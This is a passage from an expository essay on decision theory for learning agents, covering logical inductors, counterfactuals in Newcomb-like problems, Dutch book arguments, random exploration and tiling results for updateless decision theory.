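where S ranges over the possible states of the world and V is the value of each combination. For a full box and one-boxing, the conditional probability P(S | A) is 1. The causal probability P_A(S) holds fixed whatever A doesn't cause, so it stays at *p*. The physical hypothesis's $5 is therefore an average over a box that is already full or already empty, and nobody should treat it as a forecast of what a one-boxer finds.

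This changes how to interpret the logical trader's profit. A trader who believed in physical causation and understood the refund rule would price the contract on one-boxing at $10 rather than sell it for $5, because it pays out only in rounds when the agent one-boxes. She could win on every such contract and still maintain that two-boxing would have brought $11. The traders who lose money are those who use causal values to forecast the payoff of the action taken. Conditional contracts therefore push prices towards conditional expectation even if the physical hypothesis is right about the other action. Fusco notes that philosophers widely accept a connection between evidential decision theory and learning, and this is an example of it.

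Experience can still count heavily against a cruder hypothesis, under which the box is full half the time regardless of what the agent chooses. After ten rounds in which the contents matched the choice, its likelihood relative to either of the others is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But causal decision theorists don't hold this hypothesis, since they accept that choice and contents are correlated and deny that the choice causes the contents.

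| What the agent scores | One-boxes, finds $10 | Two-boxes, finds $1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal values, through conditional contracts | Logical trader gains $5 | Logical trader gains $5 | Logical hypothesis gains weight |
| Basic counterfactuals, with physical traders dominant | Gains $5, loses $5 | Gains $5, loses $5 | Physical hypothesis stays dominant |
| Probability of the payoff given the action | 1 under both | 1 under both | No change |

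The same payoffs can therefore favour the logical hypothesis, protect the physical one or leave the odds unchanged, depending on which quantity the agent scores. Someone has to choose that quantity before the agent starts learning, and doing so almost amounts to choosing a decision theory.

### Could the logical traders still win?

Demski marks the result for basic counterfactuals as something to verify. He asks whether the physical hypothesis can stay dominant forever, whether a cleverer logical trader could profit, and whether logical traders lose money or break even. In the comments he says he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose its dominance, but had not proved that it would keep it.

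One commenter asked how a bet on two-boxing can pay anything if nobody ever observes the outcome. Demski answered that traders in effect sell everything overnight at the next day's prices, and buy again to keep a position. A share in a statement that will never be proved or disproved is therefore worth its market price the next day. This is why the physical traders' valuations matter so much after the agent has one-boxed.

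The commenter replied that the price of two-boxing might not move. In the commenter's example, the logical trader sells a fixed number of contracts at any price above $1, and the physical traders buy the same number at any price below their own estimate. Every price in between balances the orders, so the market could leave two-boxing at $6 even after the physical traders raise their estimate to $11. The logical trader would then keep its $5 from one-boxing and lose nothing. Demski objected that traders in a logical inductor must vary their orders continuously with the price, and that the physical traders' new estimate should move the price. The commenter thought that very steep but continuous orders would have almost the same effect, but admitted that the example fails once other kinds of traders join the market, and the two did not settle the question.

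The definition of beating the market also matters. Garrabrant and colleagues' published definition counts possible gains, including those in worlds that never come about. Demski prefers to count only the money a trader actually makes. He mentions an unpublished proof that the two definitions agree for the standard logical induction algorithm and for a larger class of inductors.

In this example, the two definitions would give different results if prices followed the physical hypothesis exactly. A trader who sells two-boxing at $6 and buys one-boxing at $5 receives $1 immediately. The trader can lose at most that dollar on the two contracts, whatever is true of the untaken action, and ends up $10 ahead if the logical hypothesis is right. The trader could repeat this every round with no risk and a possible gain that grows without limit, which the published definition does not allow.

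That helps the logical hypothesis only a little. Suppose the logical traders keep a constant 1% of the money, and prices are the weighted average of the two hypotheses. The trade now brings in 90 cents and can cost $1, so a trader with a limited budget can afford it only a limited number of times. This limits its possible gain, so it no longer exploits the market. The published definition would therefore prevent the market from becoming certain of the physical hypothesis, but the weight on the logical one could stay at 1% forever, below the 10% the agent needs before it will one-box for the money.

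### Permissive causal decision theory

There may be nothing here to fix. Sam Eisenstat, who discussed these problems with Demski over a long period, defended a position that Demski calls the subjective theory of counterfactuals. It is modeled on probability theory. The axioms of probability require only that beliefs be coherent, for example that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. Within those constraints, how likely rain is remains up to the individual. On the subjective theory, people should likewise stop looking for the one correct procedure for working out counterfactuals and look instead for the few constraints that any rational set of counterfactual beliefs must meet.

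Demski had long resisted this because he wanted to know what the correct logical counterfactuals were and didn't believe anyone could say. He eventually realized that Eisenstat didn't think the theory needed them.

Permissive causal decision theory is a minimal version of the theory. "Causal" here covers any theory that uses counterfactuals, whether based on physical or logical causes. The agent's basic counterfactuals must match the outcome of any action it takes. Any further axioms must allow a rational agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. The agent always takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation. No rule forces it to explore, so it experiments only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh any loss from experimenting.

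Under the permissive theory, an agent can rationally start with either hypothesis. It eliminates what it can by experiment and weighs the surviving hypotheses by how plausible it finds them. Demski accepts that experiment alone cannot separate hypotheses on which an action's payoff depends on which action the agent takes. But Demski rejects the conclusion a defender of the theory would draw, that weighing the survivors by plausibility is the best anyone can do. The main reason is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ.

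Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) raises a difficulty for the logical side. Taylor imagines someone who learns that they are a robot running source code A. They take action X, then simulate A and find that it takes X. Asking what would have happened if they had taken Y means asking about a world in which A gives an output that it does not give. The logical hypothesis depends on an answer to this question after every round, since it assigns $1 to two-boxing by a program that in fact one-boxed. One of Taylor's alternatives is "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there are no facts about what would have happened. If that is right, no fact could settle the contract on the untaken action, and better evidence could not resolve the disagreement about its price.

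### Eisenstat's defence and Demski's reply

Eisenstat argued that an agent could reasonably keep believing the physical hypothesis in the repeated problem. Such an agent one-boxes only as an experiment, and each time it finds $10. It might conclude that the predictor fills the box for experiments but would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. A record of 50 experiments that each brought $10 and 50 ordinary rounds of two-boxing that each brought $1 would be consistent with this belief. To test the belief, the agent would have to one-box for the money, which it will do only after it has changed its mind.

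Demski agrees that an agent could not learn anything useful if the predictor behaved this way, but he denies that this justifies a learning rule that also protects the physical hypothesis in the ordinary problem. He argues that an agent should be able to solve the five-and-ten problem by trying both bills, and that the physical hypothesis blocks the same sort of learning here. He leaves open whether a rule that favoured the logical hypothesis would go wrong with Eisenstat's predictor.

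The two mistakes differ in how much money the agent loses and whether it notices, at least if it knows why it is one-boxing. If it wrongly adopts the logical hypothesis and faces Eisenstat's predictor, it one-boxes for the money and finds an empty box. It loses $1 compared with two-boxing, but immediately sees that something is wrong. If it wrongly keeps the physical hypothesis in the ordinary problem, it loses $9 a round compared with one-boxing and never sees an unexpected result. This favours Demski's side as a matter of design, though it doesn't show that the physical hypothesis is false.

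The comparison with the five-and-ten problem is less convincing. Taking the $10 bill exposes a false belief about it, but nothing the agent finds when it one-boxes contradicts the physical hypothesis, because the disputed claim is about what two-boxing would have earned in that same round. Demski makes a stronger claim in the comments, that it is irrational to keep thinking one-boxing earns less when it has earned more on average.

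A causal decision theorist can answer that the two groups of rounds were not alike, since the box was full in one and empty in the other. The agent earned $550 in the record above. By her reckoning, two-boxing in every round, with the boxes as they were, would have earned 50 × $11 + 50 × $1 = $600. On the logical hypothesis, two-boxing in every round would have earned $100. Another hundred rounds of two-boxing would not show which hypothesis is correct, because both predict earnings of $100, since by then the predictor expects two-boxing and leaves every box empty.

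Under both hypotheses, the agent should also make the same commitment if it can make one before the predictor acts. Committing now to one-box for the next hundred rounds brings $1,000, while committing to two-box brings $100, and both hypotheses imply this because the commitment physically causes the predictions. They therefore differ only about choices made after the prediction. Demski expects an agent using permissive causal decision theory to modify itself if it thinks it might meet a Newcomb-like problem.

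### Attempts to let the logical hypothesis win

Demski proposes restrictive counterfactual decision theory, which would add enough constraints to make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent gains experience. He doesn't want to force them to be equal at all times because in the Troll Bridge puzzle, an agent that relies on conditional expectation refuses to cross a bridge it could have crossed safely. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the constraints would have to let the agent settle on the logical hypothesis without reintroducing that failure, and Demski did not identify any that would.

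Another approach is to change the conditional contract. Traders make such a contract by combining simpler bets, one of which pays only if the action and the outcome both occur. If someone proves that the action rules out the outcome, that bet immediately becomes worthless, before the agent has tried anything. Demski would prefer a single contract that traders can't split into simpler bets, and whose price responds to what happens when the agent takes the action, not to such a proof. He concedes that this "sounds like a huge hack".

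The new contract would still give refunds, so it would not remove the problem of Garrabrant's pessimist, who keeps its money as long as the agent avoids the action. Demski thinks an agent using such contracts would most likely need a rule that stops it from becoming certain it won't take some action. Basic counterfactuals don't require that rule, since they have a value even for an action the agent is certain not to take, but they also protect the physical hypothesis.

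It would be convenient to have both, in the form of a lasting statement whose price always equals that of the conditional contract. Demski was fond of a similar idea, Stalnaker's thesis that a conditional probability is the probability of some conditional statement. He now regards the thesis as dead, because of an argument that is easy to follow in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and *p* is 0.5. Let F mean that the big box is full and O that the agent one-boxes, so that P(F | O) = 0.99 and P(F) = 0.5. Let X be the lasting statement "if the agent were to one-box, the box would be full", and suppose that its probability matches the conditional probability even after the agent learns what is in the box. Then

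P(X) = P(X | F) · P(F) + P(X | not F) · P(not F)
= P(F | O and F) · 0.5 + P(F | O and not F) · 0.5
= 1 · 0.5 + 0 · 0.5
= 0.5.

P(X) was supposed to be 0.99, but requiring the match in every state of knowledge has made it 0.5, the probability the physical hypothesis gives. Some philosophers have tried to block a step in the argument, but Demski finds the argument damning and admits that his hope for a counterfactual version of the thesis may fail for the same reason. The conflict matters less for an agent that nearly always one-boxes, because P(F) is then close to 0.99 as well.

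People could also supply the missing observation. In discussing AI systems that learn from human feedback, Demski suggests that a supervisor could correct the counterfactual expectations that look most wrong. He cautions that nobody would want to do this for every untaken action and that people are poor at giving feedback as numerical rewards. A further difficulty in Newcomb's problem is that the agent would learn which decision theory its supervisor believes, because a supervisor who reports that two-boxing would have brought $1 makes the logical trader rich, and one who reports $11 bankrupts it.

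Demski opened his 2021 post by calling the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided the mathematics worked out, and later told a commenter that he should have phrased this more modestly. In the post, he also wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". Another commenter offered a theory of logical counterfactuals that would keep them consistent with conditional expectations, but the theory had no account of learning, and whether it one-boxed depended on how one formalised the problem.

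In January 2026, a commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* was still quoting Demski's admission as evidence that decision theory is unsolved, in a list of researchers' positions compiled with the AI model Claude. The commenter also pointed to MUPI, a newer model of an agent that is uncertain about which program it is running. When this agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs about itself and its environment as if it had learned that it would take that action. It therefore doesn't need logical counterfactuals, but only because its designers chose conditional expectation for it in advance.

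## Arguments from consistency where experience is silent

Even if payoffs can't separate the physical hypothesis from the logical one, an agent might have grounds to reject one of them if holding it leads the agent to accept bets that together lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the standard case, in which bets that each look fair add up to a sure loss. Suppose at most one of two horses can win a race. A gambler gives each horse a 30% chance of winning, but gives only a 50% chance to the claim that one of the two will win. She will pay 30 cents for a $1 ticket on each horse and sell a $1 ticket on the pair for 50 cents. Whatever the result, the payouts cancel and she loses 10 cents. A bookie can find this fault from her prices alone, before the race.

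### Bets before and during the choice

Demski applies this method to counterfactuals, and *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* relies on the result. He compares an action's conditional expectation with its counterfactual expectation, which is the value the agent's own construction gives it. If the two differ, a bookie can sell the agent a contract before it chooses and buy the contract back for less as it chooses.

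Suppose that in one round of the repeated Newcomb problem, the agent thinks it is equally likely to one-box or two-box. If it believes the physical hypothesis, its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is $5 and its conditional expectation is $10.

1. Before the choice, the bookie offers a contract for 20 cents. If the agent one-boxes, the contract pays the round's winnings minus $5. If it two-boxes, the contract pays nothing. At this stage the agent's choice is one more uncertain event, so the agent uses its ordinary probabilities and values the contract at 0.5 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50. It buys.
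2. During the choice, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. The agent now compares its options by their counterfactual expectations. If it one-boxes, the contract is worth $5 − $5 = $0, and if it two-boxes, the contract is void. Selling looks 10 cents better either way, so it sells.
3. The agent has paid 20 cents, received 10 cents and holds nothing.

In general, write *c*(*a*) for the counterfactual expectation of an action and *e*(*a*) for its conditional expectation. The contract pays *c*(*a*) minus the winnings if *c*(*a*) is the larger, and the winnings minus *c*(*a*) if it is the smaller. Beforehand, the agent values it at

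P(*a*) · |*c*(*a*) − *e*(*a*)|,

and during the choice it values it at zero.

The logical hypothesis assigns each action its conditional expectation, so the bookie cannot exploit an agent that believes it. Consistency therefore favours the logical hypothesis in a case where the payoffs did not distinguish between the two hypotheses.

This argument favours the hypothesis only for the numbers in its example, though. In a smoking lesion problem where smoking is evidence of the lesion, logical dependence differs from conditional expectation, and the bookie could instead profit from the agent that uses logical dependence. Demski notes a similar difficulty for timeless decision theory, an early theory based on logical dependence. Suppose a fairly good predictor knows less than the agent does about what the agent will choose. The agent then learns nothing new about the prediction from its choice,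 so its conditional expectations favour two-boxing. A bookie could use the same bets to profit from an agent that one-boxes because of the logical connection.

### What the bookie has to assume

The agent must give the action a positive probability, because otherwise its conditional expectation is undefined and the contract is worthless from the start. In the example, the most the bookie could charge is 10*p*(1 − *p*) dollars, where *p* is the probability of one-boxing, which is $2.50 when *p* is 0.5 but only 9.9 cents when *p* is 0.01. Since a logical inductor may lose a limited amount to such bets, Demski suggests that it could disagree with its conditional expectations about rare actions for longer.

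A defender of causal decision theory can answer that an agent who knows how it chooses also knows what it will choose. Demski accepts that the argument then shows only that the two expectations must agree about the action the agent is certain to take, as they already do for a committed two-boxer. But Demski thinks realistic agents are rarely certain of their choices, and that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents who don't follow it. Causal decision theorists also rely on this second point when they cite the smoking lesion, a problem that an agent following either theory could hardly face.

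The source of the uncertainty also matters. One commenter imagined a button that nobody wants to press, and a small chance of a seizure that presses it anyway. Insurance against this is worth buying. But when the causal agent chooses, it prefers not to press and to sell the insurance, because the insurance pays nothing if it doesn't press, even though the seizure can still happen. Another critic argued more generally that when random actions can be forced on the agent, it sells the contract back only as part of the action it intends. If chance imposes a different action, the contract can still pay out, so the loss is no longer certain. Demski concedes that the bookie can't guarantee a profit from such an agent, but maintains that the theory's advice to it is still bad.

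The bookie needs to know only the agent's two expectations and its probability of one-boxing, and is indifferent to which action the agent takes. Some critics replied that by the moment of choice the agent has learned what it is doing, and may reasonably change its mind about the contract. Demski answers that the agent has made no new observation, and that even if it had, an agent that can foresee selling a contract at a loss whatever it learns should not have bought it. This answer is weaker against a causal agent that revises its probabilities as it settles on an action. Once that agent is sure of one-boxing, it is sure the big box is full, so it values the contract at $5 and keeps it.

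Finally, the bets must not change the agent's choice. When the agent chooses, the contract is worth nothing under either action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one. But a commenter pointed out that when the agent buys the contract, it might expect that owning it will change what it does later. Demski suggests shrinking the stakes, for instance by a factor of a thousand, but admits that this isn't fully convincing, because events that an agent controls might follow different laws of probability. He adds that ordinary Dutch books also assume that betting on an event doesn't change its probability.

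### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, show how to take money from a causal agent without asking it to bet on its own action. A buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25).

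A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted the first box or the second, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

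In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that the predictor left her less to choose from, but this buyer could have kept his dollar and knew that when he spent it.

An extra step turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers not to bring the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't commit to refusing the boxes on Tuesday, and he foresees that he will buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. The seller doesn't need to know more than he does, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling her what is in them.

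A long run of losses would bear out all his causal beliefs, and he would go on losing money. Suppose he plays 100 rounds, buys each box half the time and opens both boxes afterwards, and that whenever the seller is wrong she has predicted the other box. He spends $100 and finds $3 in each of 25 boxes he bought, so he is $25 down. He expected this, because he knew that a box he had bought would be full a quarter of the time. He also thought, before each choice, that each box had a 50% chance of being full, and over the 100 rounds each was full in about 50. He has even seen what the other purchase would have brought, which a player of the five-and-ten problem never does. In 75 rounds it would have made him $2.

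He may conclude instead that he is too predictable. An answer to the online question *When is CDT Dutch Bookable* considers a group of similar causal agents who must each estimate what most of the group will do. They tend to reach the same estimate, bet the same way and keep losing to the house. After enough rounds their estimates might scatter until about half bet each way, and the house could then no longer profit. If the buyer learned to choose between the boxes so that the seller couldn't predict his choice, he would gain 50 cents a round on average without giving up his causal reasoning.

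The buyer would need to be very unpredictable, however. A seller who predicted with only 55% accuracy could put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The buyer would then expect to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but would lose 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock, paper, scissors against people and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Tossing a coin isn't a complete defence either. Causal decision theory always rates at least one box at least as highly as the coin, and a seller who sees the buyer toss a coin could empty the boxes.

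### How causal decision theorists reply

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. His version of causal decision theory requires a choice to look best given the agent's beliefs when making it. None of the buyer's options meets this requirement. If he is sure he'll buy the first box, the second looks better, and if he is sure he'll walk away, both look full. Schwarz says the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no state of mind is stable, and Schwarz thinks it intuitively better not to buy.

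Schwarz uses a similar defence in *A dutch book against CDT?* against a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays $1 if she didn't. The agent may then bet that she was right, winning 50 cents or losing $1.50. Pressing and betting always loses 50 cents. Schwarz points out that not pressing is also a stable choice, since an agent who settles on it expects to win the 50 cents. He adds that a causal theory can require agents to take the best of their stable choices.

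Schwarz finds a case by Dmitri Gallow harder to deal with. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. The predictor puts nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one before. Suppose the agent holds A. If it is going to keep A, then B contains $100, so swapping would leave it $40 better off. If it is going to swap, then A contains the debt and B contains nothing, so swapping again leaves it $40 better off. The causal agent therefore swaps, and if the predictor never errs it loses $60, while an evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the set-up favours evidential agents, because the predictor leaves a debt in the causal agent's first box and nothing in the evidential agent's. The same dispute arises over who gets rich in Newcomb's problem, and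 a causal decision theorist has no more reason to concede in Gallow's case than in Newcomb's.

Several replies change causal decision theory less than adopting conditional expectation would. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who holds several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He judges each option by its worst case, so he declines both boxes, but he still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing brings $1,000 more under every distribution. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in related problems with a safe option, causal decision theory recommends the gamble only to risk-neutral agents. So the adversarial offer counts against the orthodox causal theory, but an agent can avoid the loss without valuing actions by conditional expectation.

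*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory, and argues that almost any two theories will each beat the other in some such choice. Evidential agents can also be Dutch booked, which is a stronger objection than doing worse than a rival. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) concerns the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines how many times someone wakes, each time without remembering earlier awakenings, and people disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of a half or a third. Together with earlier results, the paper implies that causal agents can be Dutch booked whichever answer they give, and that evidential agents can be if they answer a third. It attributes the causal theory's failure to letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible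 influence its choice. The physical hypothesis's $5 value for one-boxing has this defect, because it counts the possibility that a one-boxer finds the box empty, which never happens with a perfect predictor.

### Counterfactuals that have to converge

Demski treats his Dutch book as a constraint on counterfactuals, rather than replacing them with conditional expectations, because of the Troll Bridge problem. In this problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put, but if it crosses because its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent that decides by conditional expectation stays put because it can prove, by an argument like the one in the five-and-ten problem, that crossing gets it −10.

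Restrictive counterfactual decision theory is meant to block this proof by having the agent learn its counterfactual expectations separately, even though they must converge to the conditional ones. Suppose the counterfactual expectation of crossing is 10. A proof that crossing brings −10 would lower the conditional expectation, but the agent would cross anyway, because it decides by the counterfactual one. The argument for −10 needed the agent to refuse, so it fails. With no such proof, the conditional expectation stays at 10 too. The two expectations differ only in a hypothetical that never arises, so a bookie has no actual difference to exploit.

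In the repeated Newcomb problem, a run of experiments in which one-boxing brought $10 would establish the conditional expectation. The constraint would then raise the counterfactual expectation from $5 to match it. The agent would learn from experience what one-boxers find, but it would need the constraint to apply this to the counterfactual.

Demski expects convergence only when the agent gets good feedback. If the agent is patient and believes that no action does lasting harm, a large gap between the two expectations gives it a reason to test the action. An agent that fears a trap may never test it, so the gap can last.

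Demski's 2021 account left much else unfinished besides the missing constraints. In his example of an agent that crosses successfully, he stipulates that the two expectations match. He also left open what such an agent could learn in general, how it would do on other standard decision problems, and whether it would want to remain the kind of agent it is.

### Whether an agent would keep its own rule

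Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study that last kind of consistency. In their terms, an agent's properties "tile" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them in its later selves. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem because, before the prediction is made, a causal agent would prefer its later self to one-box. But this failure doesn't convert the agent to logical dependence, since it can't influence predictions already made and so has no causal reason to give up two-boxing against them.

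Conditional expectation does better in the original problem. Demski argues that if payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, a later choice makes a difference only in the situation where the agent makes it, so its earlier and later selves rank the options the same way. The argument fails when payoffs depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere. For example, if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, yet it would have paid beforehand to commit to taking only one.

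Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by choosing with the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything. Dai's later version picks a whole policy π in one step:

π* = argmax_π E(*u* | the agent's policy is π).

For this version, Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem under the fairness assumption that a policy's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that behaves identically without it and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent plans everything at once and never has to trust a later choice that it can't foresee.

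Dai's first version chooses a response to each observation *o* separately:

π*(*o*) = argmax_a E(*u* | the agent's policy responds to *o* with *a*).

This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chose red the other time, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. The theorem for this version assumes that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes a single response, that the agent knows it will follow its own rule, and that it values its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the last requirement to knowing how good your next chess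 move will be before you have found it. They present the proofs as sketches.

These theorems don't use observations. An earlier tiling result by Eisenstat required feedback on untaken actions, which *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls implausible for an agent working alone. The 2025 theorems don't need this feedback because the prior already supplies a conditional expectation for every action, but they assume those expectations without establishing whether they are accurate. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes it a poor source for such a prior. They also expect that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences in finite time.

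An agent can therefore pass both tests of consistency and still be wrong. Suppose it expects, based on its prior, that taking the $10 bill would bring nothing, and its counterfactual expectation is the same. The bookie finds no gap to exploit. The agent takes the $5 and refuses any offer to reprogram it to take the $10.

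## Exploring at random

An agent that expects nothing from the $10 bill would discover its mistake by taking the bill once. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a simple way to make this happen by having the agent take each action occasionally, whatever result it expects. Researchers call this ε-exploration, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability such as 0.01.

### Experiments the market cannot foresee

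In the five-and-ten problem, the agent checks the market's probability that it will take each bill and applies these rules in order:

1. If the probability of taking the $5 is below ε, take the $5.
2. If the probability of taking the $10 is below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher conditional expectation.

The first two rules make any confident forecast of the agent's choice wrong. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a share in "the agent takes the $5" costs half a cent. The agent then takes the $5, and whoever bought the share receives a dollar. Traders who notice this will bid up the price. If the price rises above one cent while the $10 looks better, the agent takes the $10 and the sellers profit. The price therefore stays near one cent, and the agent takes the $5 in about one round in a hundred, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict. The agent could instead decide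 when to explore by using a pseudorandom calculation that is too long for the market to run.

Random exploration bankrupts the pessimist, the rich trader who kept the price of the $10 contract low and got its money back every round. The agent now takes the $10 about once in a hundred rounds even when the $5 looks better, and the pessimist then has to pay. In the earlier example, it loses all its money in one such round. A more cautious pessimist could stake only part of its money, but it would lose some each time the agent explores and eventually have too little left to control the price.

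Garrabrant states that the agent converges to taking the $10 in all but an ε share of rounds. More exactly, the lower density of rounds in which it takes the $5 is at most ε. This means that for any number greater than ε, the share of such rounds so far falls below that number infinitely many times. At ε = 0.01, the agent gives up $5 in about one round in a hundred, an average of five cents a round.

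Agents that reason by proof can use a similar device, the chicken rule. If such an agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* (2018) pointed out that the agent never has to act on this rule. A consistent theory can't prove that the agent won't take an action that it then takes. By contrast, an agent that learns from a market has to carry out its experiments, because their results are its data.

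### What an experiment measures

An agent that explores can take the same action for two reasons. It may take the $10 because the $10 looks best, or because the exploration rule applied that round. These two routes to the action can need different amounts of computing time, and one can be much harder to predict than the other. Almost all the data on a rarely taken action come from exploration, so they show what happens when the agent takes that action unexpectedly.

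*Musings on Exploration* compares these experiments to randomised controlled trials. Doctors assign a drug by chance so that nothing about the patient beforehand influences who gets it. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the drug or from luck. But in Newcomb's problem, the prediction is also made beforehand. If the predictor can't foresee the experiment, randomising breaks the link between choice and prediction that an advocate of one-boxing cares about.

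*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with self-driving cars. In a trial, a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The trial may well show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if the manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. This makes journeys much longer than in the trial and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a single day, but it could not measure the effect of a reputation for careful driving.

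Estimates about rare actions are also less precise. To calculate a conditional expectation, the agent divides by the probability of the action, which magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 for an action it takes half the time, but 0.1 for an action it takes 1% of the time.

An agent can learn from experiments that other agents run. In the logical inductor setting, each round has its own agent, slightly more powerful than the last. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* noted that each agent learns mostly from the experiments of similar but simpler agents. Even an agent that makes only one choice can therefore benefit from exploration.

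### A reward for being predicted to take the $5

Garrabrant shows how these data can mislead an agent by changing the payoff to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000,

where Aₙ is the bill the agent takes and Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the market's probability that it will take the $5. The agent gains more by taking the $10, but it gains far more if the market expects it to take the $5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows exactly as much as the agent.

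The table leaves out the division by 1,000, which doesn't affect the choice. The probabilities are illustrative, and ε is 0.01.

| Probability of taking the $5 | Payoff if it takes the $5 | Payoff if it takes the $10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 85 | 81.25 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 60 | 57.50 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 35 | 33.75 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking the $5 in nearly every round, for a payoff of 104. Occasionally it takes the $10 as an experiment. The market's prediction was still for the $5, so the agent still collects 99 for the prediction, and its payoff is 109. After enough experiments, the agent concludes that the $10 is worth 5 more and starts taking it in ordinary rounds too. The market's probability for the $5 then falls, which reduces the payoff of both actions equally, so the $10 is still worth 5 more. In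 the end the agent takes the $10 in nearly every round for a payoff of 11, about 93 less per round than at the start. Its rare experiments with the $5 bring 6, which seems to confirm that it chose well.

The agent can't correct this by looking at its history. It earned more in the early rounds, but it can see the market's probability before it chooses, so it treats the part of the payoff that depends on that probability as fixed. Among rounds with the same probability, taking the $10 always earned more.

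The agent has made no mistake by the standard of physical causation, because the $10 does add 5 to whatever the prediction pays. An advocate of logical dependence would reply that the experiments destroyed the dependence they needed to detect. The predictor in Demski's repeated Newcomb problem was perfect and foresaw even the experiments, so one-boxing always brought $10 and two-boxing $1. An agent that followed conditional expectation would learn to one-box from those data, but here it learns the equivalent of two-boxing. What it learns depends on whether the predictor can foresee its experiments, so the choice of exploration method can decide between the constructions before the agent has any data.

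### Weaker predictors and imitators

Giving the agent more computing power than the predictor doesn't help. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor is the agent's own market from the day before, and the payoff is

Uₙ = 1,000,000 · Pₙ₋₁(one-box) + 1,000 if the agent two-boxes.

The agent can calculate yesterday's prices, so it knows the prediction before it acts. Ideally it would one-box, expecting about $1,000,000 from one-boxing and only about $1,000 from two-boxing, because a predictor would normally foresee two-boxing.

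Suppose, again with ε = 0.01, that the agent settles on one-boxing. The predictor then gives one-boxing a probability of 0.99, and an ordinary round pays $990,000. In the rare rounds when the agent experiments with two-boxing, the predictor doesn't foresee it, so the agent gets $991,000. The conditional expectation of two-boxing is therefore $991,000 rather than $1,000, and the agent switches to two-boxing, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on one-boxing. Once it two-boxes in 99% of rounds, an ordinary round pays $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An experiment with one-boxing pays only $10,000, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

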